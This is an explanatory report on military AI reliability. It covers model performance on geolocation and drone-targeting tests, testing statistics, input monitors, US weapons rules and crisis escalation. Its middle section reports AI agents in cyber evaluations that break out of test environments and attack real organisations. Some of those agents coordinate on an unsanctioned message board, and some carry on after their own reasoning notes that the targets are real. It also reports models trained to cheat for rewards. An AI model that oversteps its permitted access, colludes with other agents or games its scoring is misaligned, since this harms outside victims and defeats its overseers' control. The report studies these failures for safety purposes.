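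That rise is hard to interpret. The models may have become more tolerant of harm as the simulation went on, but a simulated war also gets worse, and human planners might accept more casualties in a worse war. Drinkall did not set out to compare the models' choices with correct answers, which he thinks strategic decisions rarely have. The difference between models is more informative. Llama chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini. Drinkall concludes that when a military picks a model, it also picks a level of legal and moral risk. Ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and coding would not measure that risk.

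All three models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of this benchmark on the models of 2026. The Vals study used newer models but a different task, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether target choices have got better or worse. Drinkall used off-the-shelf models and does not claim to predict how military versions would behave.

### Where strong performance runs out

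*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, September 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how well such models handle intelligence and weapons work. Anthropic built the tests to find out what a malicious user could gain from its models and from two Chinese ones, but the results also show where performance drops.

In one test, models had to say where 6,000 social-media photographs had been taken, using only the picture. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres. The best players of an online geography game have a median error of 151 kilometres on a similar task, though not with the same pictures. But Mythos Preview came within one kilometre for only 23.7 percent of the photographs. That accuracy would satisfy an analyst who wanted to know which city someone was in, but it would be useless for deciding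 where to drop a bomb.

One photograph showed a pub in Cape Town. Claude Mythos 5 placed it correctly, but two other Anthropic models focused on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5, after some confusion, answered Melbourne. Both models started from a real clue but reached the wrong country, as often happens with fluent wrong answers.

Models can also process far more material than people can. In another test, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a set of invented social-media posts from two protest movements, which a person would need two and a half hours just to read. A reviewer who checked such an answer properly would lose most of the time the model had saved.

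Anthropic also asked models to write the control software for a simulated drone that had to hit a vehicle. The test marked the vehicle in the first camera frame, and the software had to track it from there. The hit rate fell steeply as the vehicle became harder to see or follow.

| Vehicle in the simulation | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, in bright colours | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
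| Moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| In colours close to its surroundings | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys. Matviyuk also complains that camouflage is a problem for automatic targeting in Ukraine.

A navigation test resembles the case of the border drone. The models were told that the satellite signal might disappear or become false, but not when or how. When it disappeared, Opus 5's software detected the loss and got roughly a third of its flights to within five metres of the destination. The software from Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 kept relying on the signal, and its flights ended more than a hundred metres away. When the signal drifted slowly instead of disappearing, every model's software did badly.

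The models had 12 practice flights in each setting to discover what was going wrong, so these aren't quite failures in unanticipated circumstances. They are better evidence that high scores in easy conditions do little to predict performance in hard ones. The simulation was crude, and Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, since a real engineer would have better cameras, the internet and other people to help. Newer models may also be able to handle the hard settings quite soon. Anthropic's tests predate Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appear in the Vals study, and nobody seems to have published the same measurements for them.

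### Agents that attacked real organisations

To test whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, developers and government institutes give them a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to find. They usually switch off the safeguards that block such behaviour in public versions, to find out what the model itself can do. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real targets.

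In the first case, OpenAI's designers had assumed that the test environment was sealed, but the agents broke out through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The designers had also assumed that the agents were isolated from one another, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack.

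The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Scharre and IDA had warned that identical machines could repeat one another's errors. These agents could also pass ideas to one another, so one agent's departure from the task could spread to hundreds.

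The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Anthropic had assumed that test environments built by a partner company, Irregular, had no internet access, and its instructions told the models so. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open. Three models used it to break into the systems of three real organisations:

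- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, its written reasoning recognised that the company's systems were real, and it carried on. Nobody intervened.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, one of them at a security company, whose systems the agent then entered. The registry's own security systems removed the software in less than an hour.
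- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped by itself.

The earliest of these attacks happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July. The two victims it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

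The third disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the activity took place from 25 to 28 July and the attempts were unsuccessful.

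In this case, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It evidently expected the agents to keep to the exercise, but some did not. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and that the person one agent had targeted rejected the code it offered. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the activity had spread over several days.

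The measured rate of such behaviour depends heavily on the denominator, as it did with Patriot. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, while the six runs in Anthropic's original disclosure are about one in 23,500 of the runs the company searched. Most of the runs it searched probably never had an open connection, so the smaller rate is weak evidence of what an agent does when it has one.

### Generalisation, specification or containment?

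Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had been told there was no internet, so they "arguably reasonably" took the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic also found it reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real target.

Anthropic had revised its view on both points by September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various stages of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the target was real made the model mention possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs one at a time, were much more likely to classify them as coming from a real system. The research model continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped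 the first time by chance.

Anthropic now describes the behavior as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and as recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It also regrets using what its models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed. That caution is right, and it applies to the new explanation too, because "biased reasoning" describes a pattern in the model's text and actions, and the company's attempts to look inside the model gave only weak evidence of anything more. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

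The instructions were also poor. None of the prompts listed the systems the agent was allowed to attack. They said there was no internet access but did not forbid using it, so the agent had no rule to follow when the statement proved false. Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", and to check that every exercise has a solution. Better instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked far less often when reruns included clues that it had no authorisation. The experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that better instructions would have helped less with that model.

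Part of the explanation may be a failure of generalisation like that of the agent in CoinRun. Anthropic trains its models mostly in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure will nearly always be right in training, but it will be wrong when the situation is real. Anthropic thinks its models may have this bias, but it found no single root cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

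Anthropic probably made things worse by releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises that included impossible tasks, for which the only rewarded response was to accept failure. It had also trained a version with these exercises, but employees found the one without them much more usable. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. That looks like a specification problem, in which a system pursues the score instead of the purpose of the exercise. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tried it on eight of its released models, none of which attacked. A variant that it had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked in 38 percent of runs. This shows that rewarding cheating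 can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI.

Anthropic says that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is surely true, but the failed isolation explains only how the agents reached real victims. It does not explain why the agents attacked them, and there was no such failure in the British tests.

Newer models do better, though it is hard to say by how much. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Before every such action, the newer models had correctly written that the environment was simulated. The experiment therefore can't establish what they would do to a real target, and testing them on one would be irresponsible.

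A military agent would be more like the agents in the British tests, because it can't do its job while isolated from outside systems. It would be deliberately connected to real networks or drones, so only its training, its instructions and any monitoring would keep it within its task. Armies also make their exercises as realistic as they can, so an agent that had learned its work in them might treat the first days of a real war as another exercise.

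## How much can testing and monitoring rule out?

Suppose the border drone's developers fly it 3,000 times before anyone relies on it, and it never strays. If it were prone to failing on one flight in 100, these tests would almost certainly have shown it, but they would probably miss a failure that occurs on one flight in 10,000.

If each flight fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n flights all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would still turn up 5 percent of the time:

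$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Any higher failure rate would make the clean record even less likely, so 3/n is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

A hundred drones, each making ten flights a day, would need more than eight years to complete three million test flights. A single failure during those flights would raise the number required to about 4.7 million. Patriot missile systems shot down about one in 20,000 coalition flights in 2003. Ruling out that risk beforehand would have taken about 60,000 test flights without a failure, more than the coalition flew in those 30 days of war.

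The bound also holds only for conditions like those the testers sampled. If a share q of real missions takes place in conditions that no trial covered, the overall failure rate could be as high as $(1-q)\cdot 3/n + q$. With 3,000 failure-free trials and 5 percent of missions over untested terrain, this upper limit is about 5.1 percent. Three million more failure-free trials over the tested terrain would lower it only to 5.0 percent.

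The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand flights over one valley in one fortnight share the same season and much the same weather, so they provide little more evidence about weather than a handful of flights would. Trials of a decision-support system also need to include its users. Opinio Juris argues for testing the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work. This is right, but it makes every trial much slower, because a computer can label a million pictures overnight, far more than a trained crew could review in that time.

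### Safety levels for unfamiliar data

Safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment often set levels that correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates. In aviation, these range from about one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared these levels with what neural networks could do. Its examples put missile launch and friend-or-foe identification in the top two levels.

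The best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one picture in a hundred, and they fall much further short of aviation standards when they run continuously. A classifier that processes ten pictures a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour. To meet even aviation's loosest standard, it would have to be right about 99.999997 percent of the time.

This comparison is harsh because it counts every wrong label as a failure of the whole system. A tracker that sees the same lorry in hundreds of frames can still identify it correctly when a few of the labels are wrong. Lohn accepts that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts are sufficiently independent, but successive frames often aren't. An angle that causes the model to mislabel the lorry in one frame will probably do the same in the next.

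Lohn also thinks people exaggerate how brittle neural networks are. He tested five standard networks on a thousand pictures that he blurred, darkened, speckled or partly covered, each at ten strengths. Accuracy often fell gradually, though the pattern varied with the network and the disturbance. Many small blotches, like falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch that hid the same share of the picture. The experiment is decent evidence about weather and dirty lenses, but weaker evidence about a new sensor or a new kind of decoy, because it increased each disturbance in steps and those changes arrive all at once.

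Lohn proposes adding safety levels for unfamiliar data. Certifiers would sort conditions by how far they are from the training data, estimate how often each kind will occur, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. The invented figures below show how this would work.

| Conditions, compared with training | Share of uses | Failure rate there | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
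| Near | 7% | 0.5% | 0.035% |
| Somewhat different | 2% | 3% | 0.06% |
| Far | 0.9% | 20% | 0.18% |
| Very far | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |
| All | 100% | | about 0.43% |

An ordinary test would give a failure rate of 0.1 percent, less than a quarter of the true rate. The last two kinds of condition make up 1 percent of uses but cause more than half of the failures, so a buyer with a limited budget should spend much of it on those conditions.

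The column of shares is the weak point, because nobody knows before a war how often a system will meet far or very far conditions, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance. Lohn suggests that rough categories may have to do. He also remarks that an enemy, unlike snow, will change its behaviour to interfere with an algorithm. If an enemy discovered the weakness and raised the share of far conditions from 0.9 to 10 percent, with an equal drop in the share of familiar ones, the overall failure rate would rise to about 2.2 percent. The proposal is still worth adopting because certifiers would have to write down the shares they assume, which others could then dispute.

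### Where to look for failures

Simulated trials cost little and let developers stage missions that would be too dangerous or provocative in reality, such as repeatedly flying a drone across a border. But the 3/n bound then applies to the failure rate in simulation. If the simulated lakes never reflect the sun, a million flights without a failure are no evidence of how the drone handles glare. Developers can check for such gaps by running a few hundred missions both in simulation and in the field. If the results disagree, they have little reason to trust the simulator on missions that nobody has flown.

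Stress tests, like those D'Amour and colleagues ran, start from a suspected weakness, such as trouble with fog or a different camera. The testers pick hard cases on purpose, so the failure rate in a stress test is not an estimate of the rate in the field. The tests also will not find a weakness that nobody suspected.

A red team is a group of people who try to make a system fail and are free to ignore the test plan. The Marines with the cardboard box were an informal red team. A red team can discover problems the developers never imagined, but when it finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret. The system may be robust, or the team may have been unimaginative or short of time. No bound like 3/n can be calculated from the team's unsuccessful attempts, because they are not a random sample.

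Staged deployment exposes a system to real conditions while limiting the damage it can do. Lohn notes that US weapons reach initial operating capability before full deployment, and that makers of driverless cars began with limited numbers in confined places. This works well when the early stage resembles the later ones, but the early record of a weapon introduced in peacetime covers only peacetime conditions. Patriot could have spent years in service without encountering the wartime ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile.

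An armed force can also run a system in shadow mode, in which the system makes recommendations that nobody acts on, and compare them with what people decided. That is safe and realistic, but it cannot show how an enemy would react to the system's own actions.

All these methods make more sense for a narrow task than for a general-purpose model. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of NGA argues for accrediting models for specific uses, with statistical scores, rather than declaring them safe for government in general. He is right about this, because a failure rate is meaningful only for a stated set of conditions. He goes too far in calling the conflict between safety and performance false. A more accurate model is usually safer at the same task, but testing it takes time, and soldiers have to do without it in the meantime.

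### Detecting unfamiliar input

Since tests cannot cover every situation, developers can add a monitor that checks each input during use and raises an alarm if it looks unfamiliar. Lohn describes several types. Some check the model's confidence across the possible labels, but as described earlier, a model can label a picture of an irrigation pipe "launcher" with very high confidence. Others examine internal quantities such as gradients, which show how the model's output would change if its adjustable values changed. A third type compares the new input with the training data.

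A common comparison uses the list of numbers, z, that the network computes from a picture just before it chooses a label. The developer records the average list μ for the training pictures and a table Σ of how the numbers vary together, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

This distance is measured relative to the usual spread, so a difference in a number counts for more the less that number varied in training. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

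Conformal prediction is a method for choosing such thresholds with a guarantee. Suppose an air force has 99 labelled pictures that the model did not see in training. It gives each one a misfit score, equal to one minus the model's confidence in the correct label, and takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. For a new picture, the system returns every label whose misfit score is no higher than the threshold. The result might be "launcher", "launcher or truck", or no label at all.

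If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, the misfit score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being within the threshold, in which case the system includes the correct label in its list. This holds for any model, though a poor one will return longer lists.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old pictures and the new one could swap places without changing any probabilities. A picture from a new country breaks that assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 1 percent of the pictures show snow, a system could leave out the correct label for every one of them and still meet its 90 percent target.

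Statisticians can partly correct for this. If they know how much more or less common each kind of picture is in the new country, they can reweight the old scores. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) instead describes a method that adjusts the threshold after each prediction according to whether it was right, which keeps the long-run error rate near the target even as conditions change. This requires someone to learn the correct answer soon after each prediction, as weather forecasters do. The operators of a one-way attack drone with no video link may never learn what it hit.

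A monitor can use the same ranking to set its false-alarm rate at, say, 1 percent of familiar pictures. At ten pictures a second, that would still produce 360 false alarms an hour, unless the software merged alarms from neighbouring frames. The calculation also does not guarantee how many unfamiliar pictures the monitor will catch.

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that there can be no general guarantee that a detector will learn to recognise unfamiliar pictures. The training data contains only familiar pictures, so it holds no information about what unfamiliar ones will look like. If the two can overlap, as when an enemy uses the same model of lorry as local farmers, no training method can approach the best possible detector in every case. Even without overlap, learning can fail for some families of detector. They also proved that detection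 can be learned under narrower conditions, for example when there is no overlap, there are finitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors is flexible enough. The impossibility results concern guarantees across all possible unfamiliar pictures, so a detector may still do well on the ones it actually meets.

Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common monitors detect whether a classifier is unsure or its internal numbers are unusual, which is not the same as detecting whether the input is unfamiliar. For example, a network that has learned only to separate launchers from trucks may discard the details that would show that a pipe is neither. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data do not solve this problem.

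The 2026 evidence on monitoring is mixed. In Anthropic's drone simulation, a lost satellite signal was easier to detect than a slow drift in the readings, probably because each reading was so close to the last. Monitors that track AI agents' actions rather than their inputs took days or longer to reveal that summer's attacks on real targets.

### What should the system do after an alarm?

An alarm is useful only if there is something safer to do next. Camacho lists the usual options: the system can switch to a degraded mode, fall back on simple rules, or hand control to a person. It can also run several models side by side and suppress any action on which they disagree. This last option is less reliable if the models learned from the same pictures, because they may agree on the same mistake.

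Lohn points out that some systems have no safe way to stop operating. A car without a steering wheel, for example, can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. He sees the same problem in military systems that have lost communications and in cyber defences that act too fast for people to intervene.

Combat makes several ordinary fallbacks dangerous:

- **Stopping.** A stationary boat is an easy target and an obstacle, as the Navy found when a second drone boat ran into a stalled one. A gun that stops firing because an incoming missile looks unfamiliar leaves the ship undefended.
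- **Returning home.** A drone that has lost its position may fly the wrong way, since it needs the faulty navigation to find home. The border drone could go deeper into the neighbour's territory. Even if its navigation works, its route may lead an enemy to the people who launched it.
- **Landing or self-destructing.** Landing can hand the drone to the enemy, and an explosion over a town can kill people.
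- **Asking a person.** Jamming may have cut the link. If it hasn't, the person may have as little time as the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who had about a minute.

The right fallback therefore depends on the stage of the mission. If an attack drone's target identification becomes uncertain while the drone is still over open sea, it can usually break off with little loss, and planners can choose routes that keep this option open for as long as possible. Some missions will have no acceptable fallback in the last few seconds. A monitor is of limited use then, and the commander has to rely on earlier test results.

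### What the American rules require

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". These requirements are meant to reduce unintended engagements, which in the 2023 version include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage".

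The directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its intended time, area and other limits to break off or ask its operator before continuing. This is a good fallback rule where the link to the operator works. The directive also recognises a trade-off between safety and combat effectiveness, stating that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

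The directive gives no failure rate or number of trials, so "sufficient confidence" could mean 300 trials without a failure or three million. It requires a Pentagon official to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but none seem to be public. Developers must verify that the AI is robust and show that they can reprogram it quickly, though the directive leaves the method to them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore slightly overstates the gap when it says the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

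Its scope leaves a bigger gap, because it excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It doesn't cover the border drone, wouldn't cover an AI agent that attacks computer networks, and probably wouldn't cover software that only recommends targets. Other Pentagon rules on buying and testing still apply to these systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would close part of the gap.

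Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Several kinds are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden missile attacks. Patriot does much the same job, so a system like the one that shot down the Tornado might need realistic tests but no senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

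The directive may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. As of early November, the 2023 version still seems to be the latest one public. Gallego (2026), a US senator, has asked the department how it will balance rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate such weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians.

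### Less testing, faster approval

Directive 3000.09 assigns much of the testing and monitoring to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent Pentagon official whose office oversees tests under realistic conditions. The office sets standards for the tests, collecting data once a weapon is in service, and retesting after changes.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save about $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that it might leave the office unable to oversee critical programmes. The armed services still run tests through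 their own agencies, but those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 listed test and evaluation among the barriers to rapid fielding and set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. It also directed the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The stated reason was that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfect models.

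Thirty days allows a lot of automated testing but little testing with people. A team that ran 100 realistic trials a day would finish with 3,000. If none of them failed, that would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. According to an Opinio Juris article, AI companies' own tests of their language models are static and put nobody under pressure. The Pentagon therefore cannot simply rely on the developers' results to save time. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre also shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, according to the same article.

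A later memorandum, dated 28 September 2026, shows how faster approval works in practice for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it forbids a military service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must issue interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk, and commanders should count delay as a risk in itself.

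Some of this is sensible, because a second review of identical equipment for an identical job produces little new evidence, and a base under drone attack can't wait years. But a jammer that is safe at a desert base may interfere with aircraft near a city airport, and someone has to recognise the change of location as material. Officials also have an incentive to approve requests, because they must sign an explanation for any they reject. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

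The US military may soon have to rely more on monitoring. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Models that change after approval

A clean test record applies only to the version of the model that was tested. D'Amour and colleagues found that a retrained model can have different weaknesses even when its test score stays the same, so in principle the count of clean trials restarts from zero with each new version. A team that ran 100 realistic trials a day and received a new version every month would complete only about 3,000 trials on each. Even with no failures, its upper bound on the failure rate would stay at about 1 in 1,000, however many years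 it kept testing.

Some evidence from testing the old version still applies to the new one. Developers can rerun old cases automatically and concentrate new trials on cases where the two versions behave differently. The Department of Defense requires tests after changes to check that critical safety features have not degraded, and a new senior review if the algorithms, targets or environment differ substantially from those already approved. But it also wants developers to be able to reprogram weapons quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Both requirements are reasonable, but a quick fix during a war leaves little time to check what else it changed.

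Some systems could keep learning during use. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that approval means less for these systems, because it applies to a system at one point in time. An enemy could also mislead such a system, for instance by driving decoys past it until it learned to ignore real vehicles. The danger is mostly in the future, as the article acknowledges that the drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 were not adapting to battlefield data.

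Camacho describes two ways to keep some control. Developers can retrain a model away from the battlefield and upload it after validation, or the weapon can carry two models, one that acts and one that learns, and replace the first with the second only when the second passes its checks. The first method is slower, and the second needs onboard checks good enough to replace a test team. Freezing the model avoids both problems, but the model gradually goes out of date.

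The armed forces first have to know when a commercial model has changed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 Pentagon software teams that use AI to write or test code must record the models and versions they use. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The June presidential memorandum seeks contract terms that prevent companies from disabling or materially modifying an AI system the government relies on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Such terms should stop a supplier from changing a model after the military has tested it. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would also be unable to switch the model off, and would have to persuade the military to do it.

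## How could one failure become an international crisis?

Most failures that get past testing and monitoring end with a crashed drone or a wrong label that somebody deletes. For one to become a crisis between states, it has to lead to an act or false report that affects another country. That country also has to believe it was deliberate, feel pressure to respond before it knows more, and have no quick way to learn the truth.

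Like the border drone, a mistaken boarding at sea could cause an international crisis. Suppose a navy's decision-support system combines satellite pictures with ship-tracking records and wrongly reports that a foreign merchant ship is carrying missile parts. A commander trusts the report and sends an armed boarding party.

| Step | Border drone | Mistaken boarding | What can stop it here |
|---|---|---|---|
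| 1. The error becomes an act | The drone loses its position and crosses the border | Armed sailors climb aboard an innocent ship | An operator notices the drift, or an officer checks the ship's records |
| 2. The other state takes it for deliberate | Radar operators see a military aircraft over their territory | The ship's government knows that an officer gave the order | The drone is alone and unarmed, or the sailors only inspect the cargo |
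| 3. The other state feels it must answer at once | The drone may be gone in minutes | There are hours or days, unless somebody gets hurt | Nobody has died, so leaders can wait |
| 4. Nobody corrects the mistake in time | The drone has no crew and perhaps no radio link | The sailors can open the containers and report what they find | A phone call, an apology or the release of the ship |

A boarding is hard to explain as an accident, because an officer ordered it. The navy's government has to say that its software was wrong, which outsiders can't easily check. But the people on the scene can find out that the containers hold rice, apologise and leave. The drone's crossing is easier to explain as an accident, because every government knows that aircraft lose their way, but there is nobody aboard to ask. The boarding will therefore probably end at the fourth step, and the drone's crossing at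 the third, when the neighbour decides that one unarmed aircraft isn't worth a fight.

Autonomy makes it harder to judge the intent behind an attack, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. If an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country cannot tell whether political leaders meant it as a signal. Human troops create the same difficulty when they exceed their orders. But a human officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a machine follows its programming even where its commander would have wanted something else. The government responsible may struggle to explain an attack that no leader decided on and that was not a malfunction.

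Autonomy can also leave people unable to correct a mistake, because nobody can call back a drone that works without a radio link. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news that their governments had agreed on peace had not yet reached them.

### States often absorb accidents

In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars against each other, but the missile killed nobody, and Pakistan protested instead of firing back. India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly.

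A country may find the loss of an uncrewed aircraft even easier to accept. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone.

Better information can also calm a crisis. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and some early reports blamed Russia. Within about a day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Software that sorts radar tracks and satellite pictures faster could speed up such corrections. CNAS accepts that AI might make military power more transparent and so reduce miscalculation.

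These cases are good evidence that one stray drone is unlikely to start a war. They are weaker evidence about a stray drone during a confrontation, because tension makes every step more likely to go wrong. Suppose that in quiet times each of the last three steps has a 10 percent chance of going wrong. An error that reaches the neighbour then becomes a crisis one time in 1,000. If tension raises each chance to 50 percent, the figure becomes one in eight. A long record of absorbed accidents is therefore compatible with a serious danger. These numbers are invented, and nobody has counted real incidents well enough to replace them.

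### Systems that react to each other

So far, people on the other side have decided how to respond. If an automated system responds instead, the second and third steps can merge, because the system reacts to what it detects whether or not anyone intended it.

The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another's sales. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, puts the loss at around a trillion dollars within minutes. Much simpler programs can escalate in the same way. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a biology book about flies. One program always charged 0.998 times its rival's price, and the other always charged 1.27 times its rival's. Both programs worked as instructed, but each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the book reached more than $23 million before anybody noticed.

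Two military systems could get into a similar loop if each responded to the other's moves with slightly more force. For example, a patrol drone might move a little closer each time its counterpart did, or a jammer might raise its power in response to another jammer.

Military escalation could be harder to stop than a market crash, but it could also be slower. A five-second halt in futures trading helped stop the 2010 crash, prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. Nobody has the authority to halt two opposing armies, and a missile strike cannot be undone. However, trading programs share one market and react in fractions of a second, while drones and ships take time to move, which gives people time to act. The comparison with markets therefore fits cyber defences and jammers better than it fits border patrols.

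One failure could more easily become a crisis if armed forces remove people from decisions to gain speed. The Center for a New American Security describes a competition in which each side hands more decisions to machines because it expects the other to do so, even though both would prefer to keep people in charge. Routine military accidents might then escalate before anyone could intervene.

### One model in many places

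Identical weapons can repeat one another's errors. When several headquarters, agencies or allies use the same model to interpret information, it can also undermine the check that would have caught the error.

Suppose two independent warning systems each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of nights. Both will raise one on the same night only about once in 10,000 nights, so officers are right to take two alarms much more seriously than one. But if the same model interprets the data for both systems and makes the same mistakes with both, false alarms from both could occur together on one night in 100, and the officers would still read them as strong confirmation.

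Claude Opus 5.5's mistake about the school in Minab suggests how this could happen with language models. It marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, so if two intelligence offices each ran it once on the same pictures, both would end up with the school marked nearly half the time. An officer who compared their answers might well conclude that the offices had found the same target independently.

No known international crisis has started this way. Language models' outputs also vary from one run to the next, so copies of one model will give different answers more often than copies of an ordinary image classifier would. This variation helps if somebody runs the model several times and examines the differences, but not if each office runs it once and passes on the result.

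### Nuclear warning and command

All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The seven states' statements still allow AI to be used in everything that comes before the decision, such as judging whether a signal is a missile or summarising what an opponent is doing.

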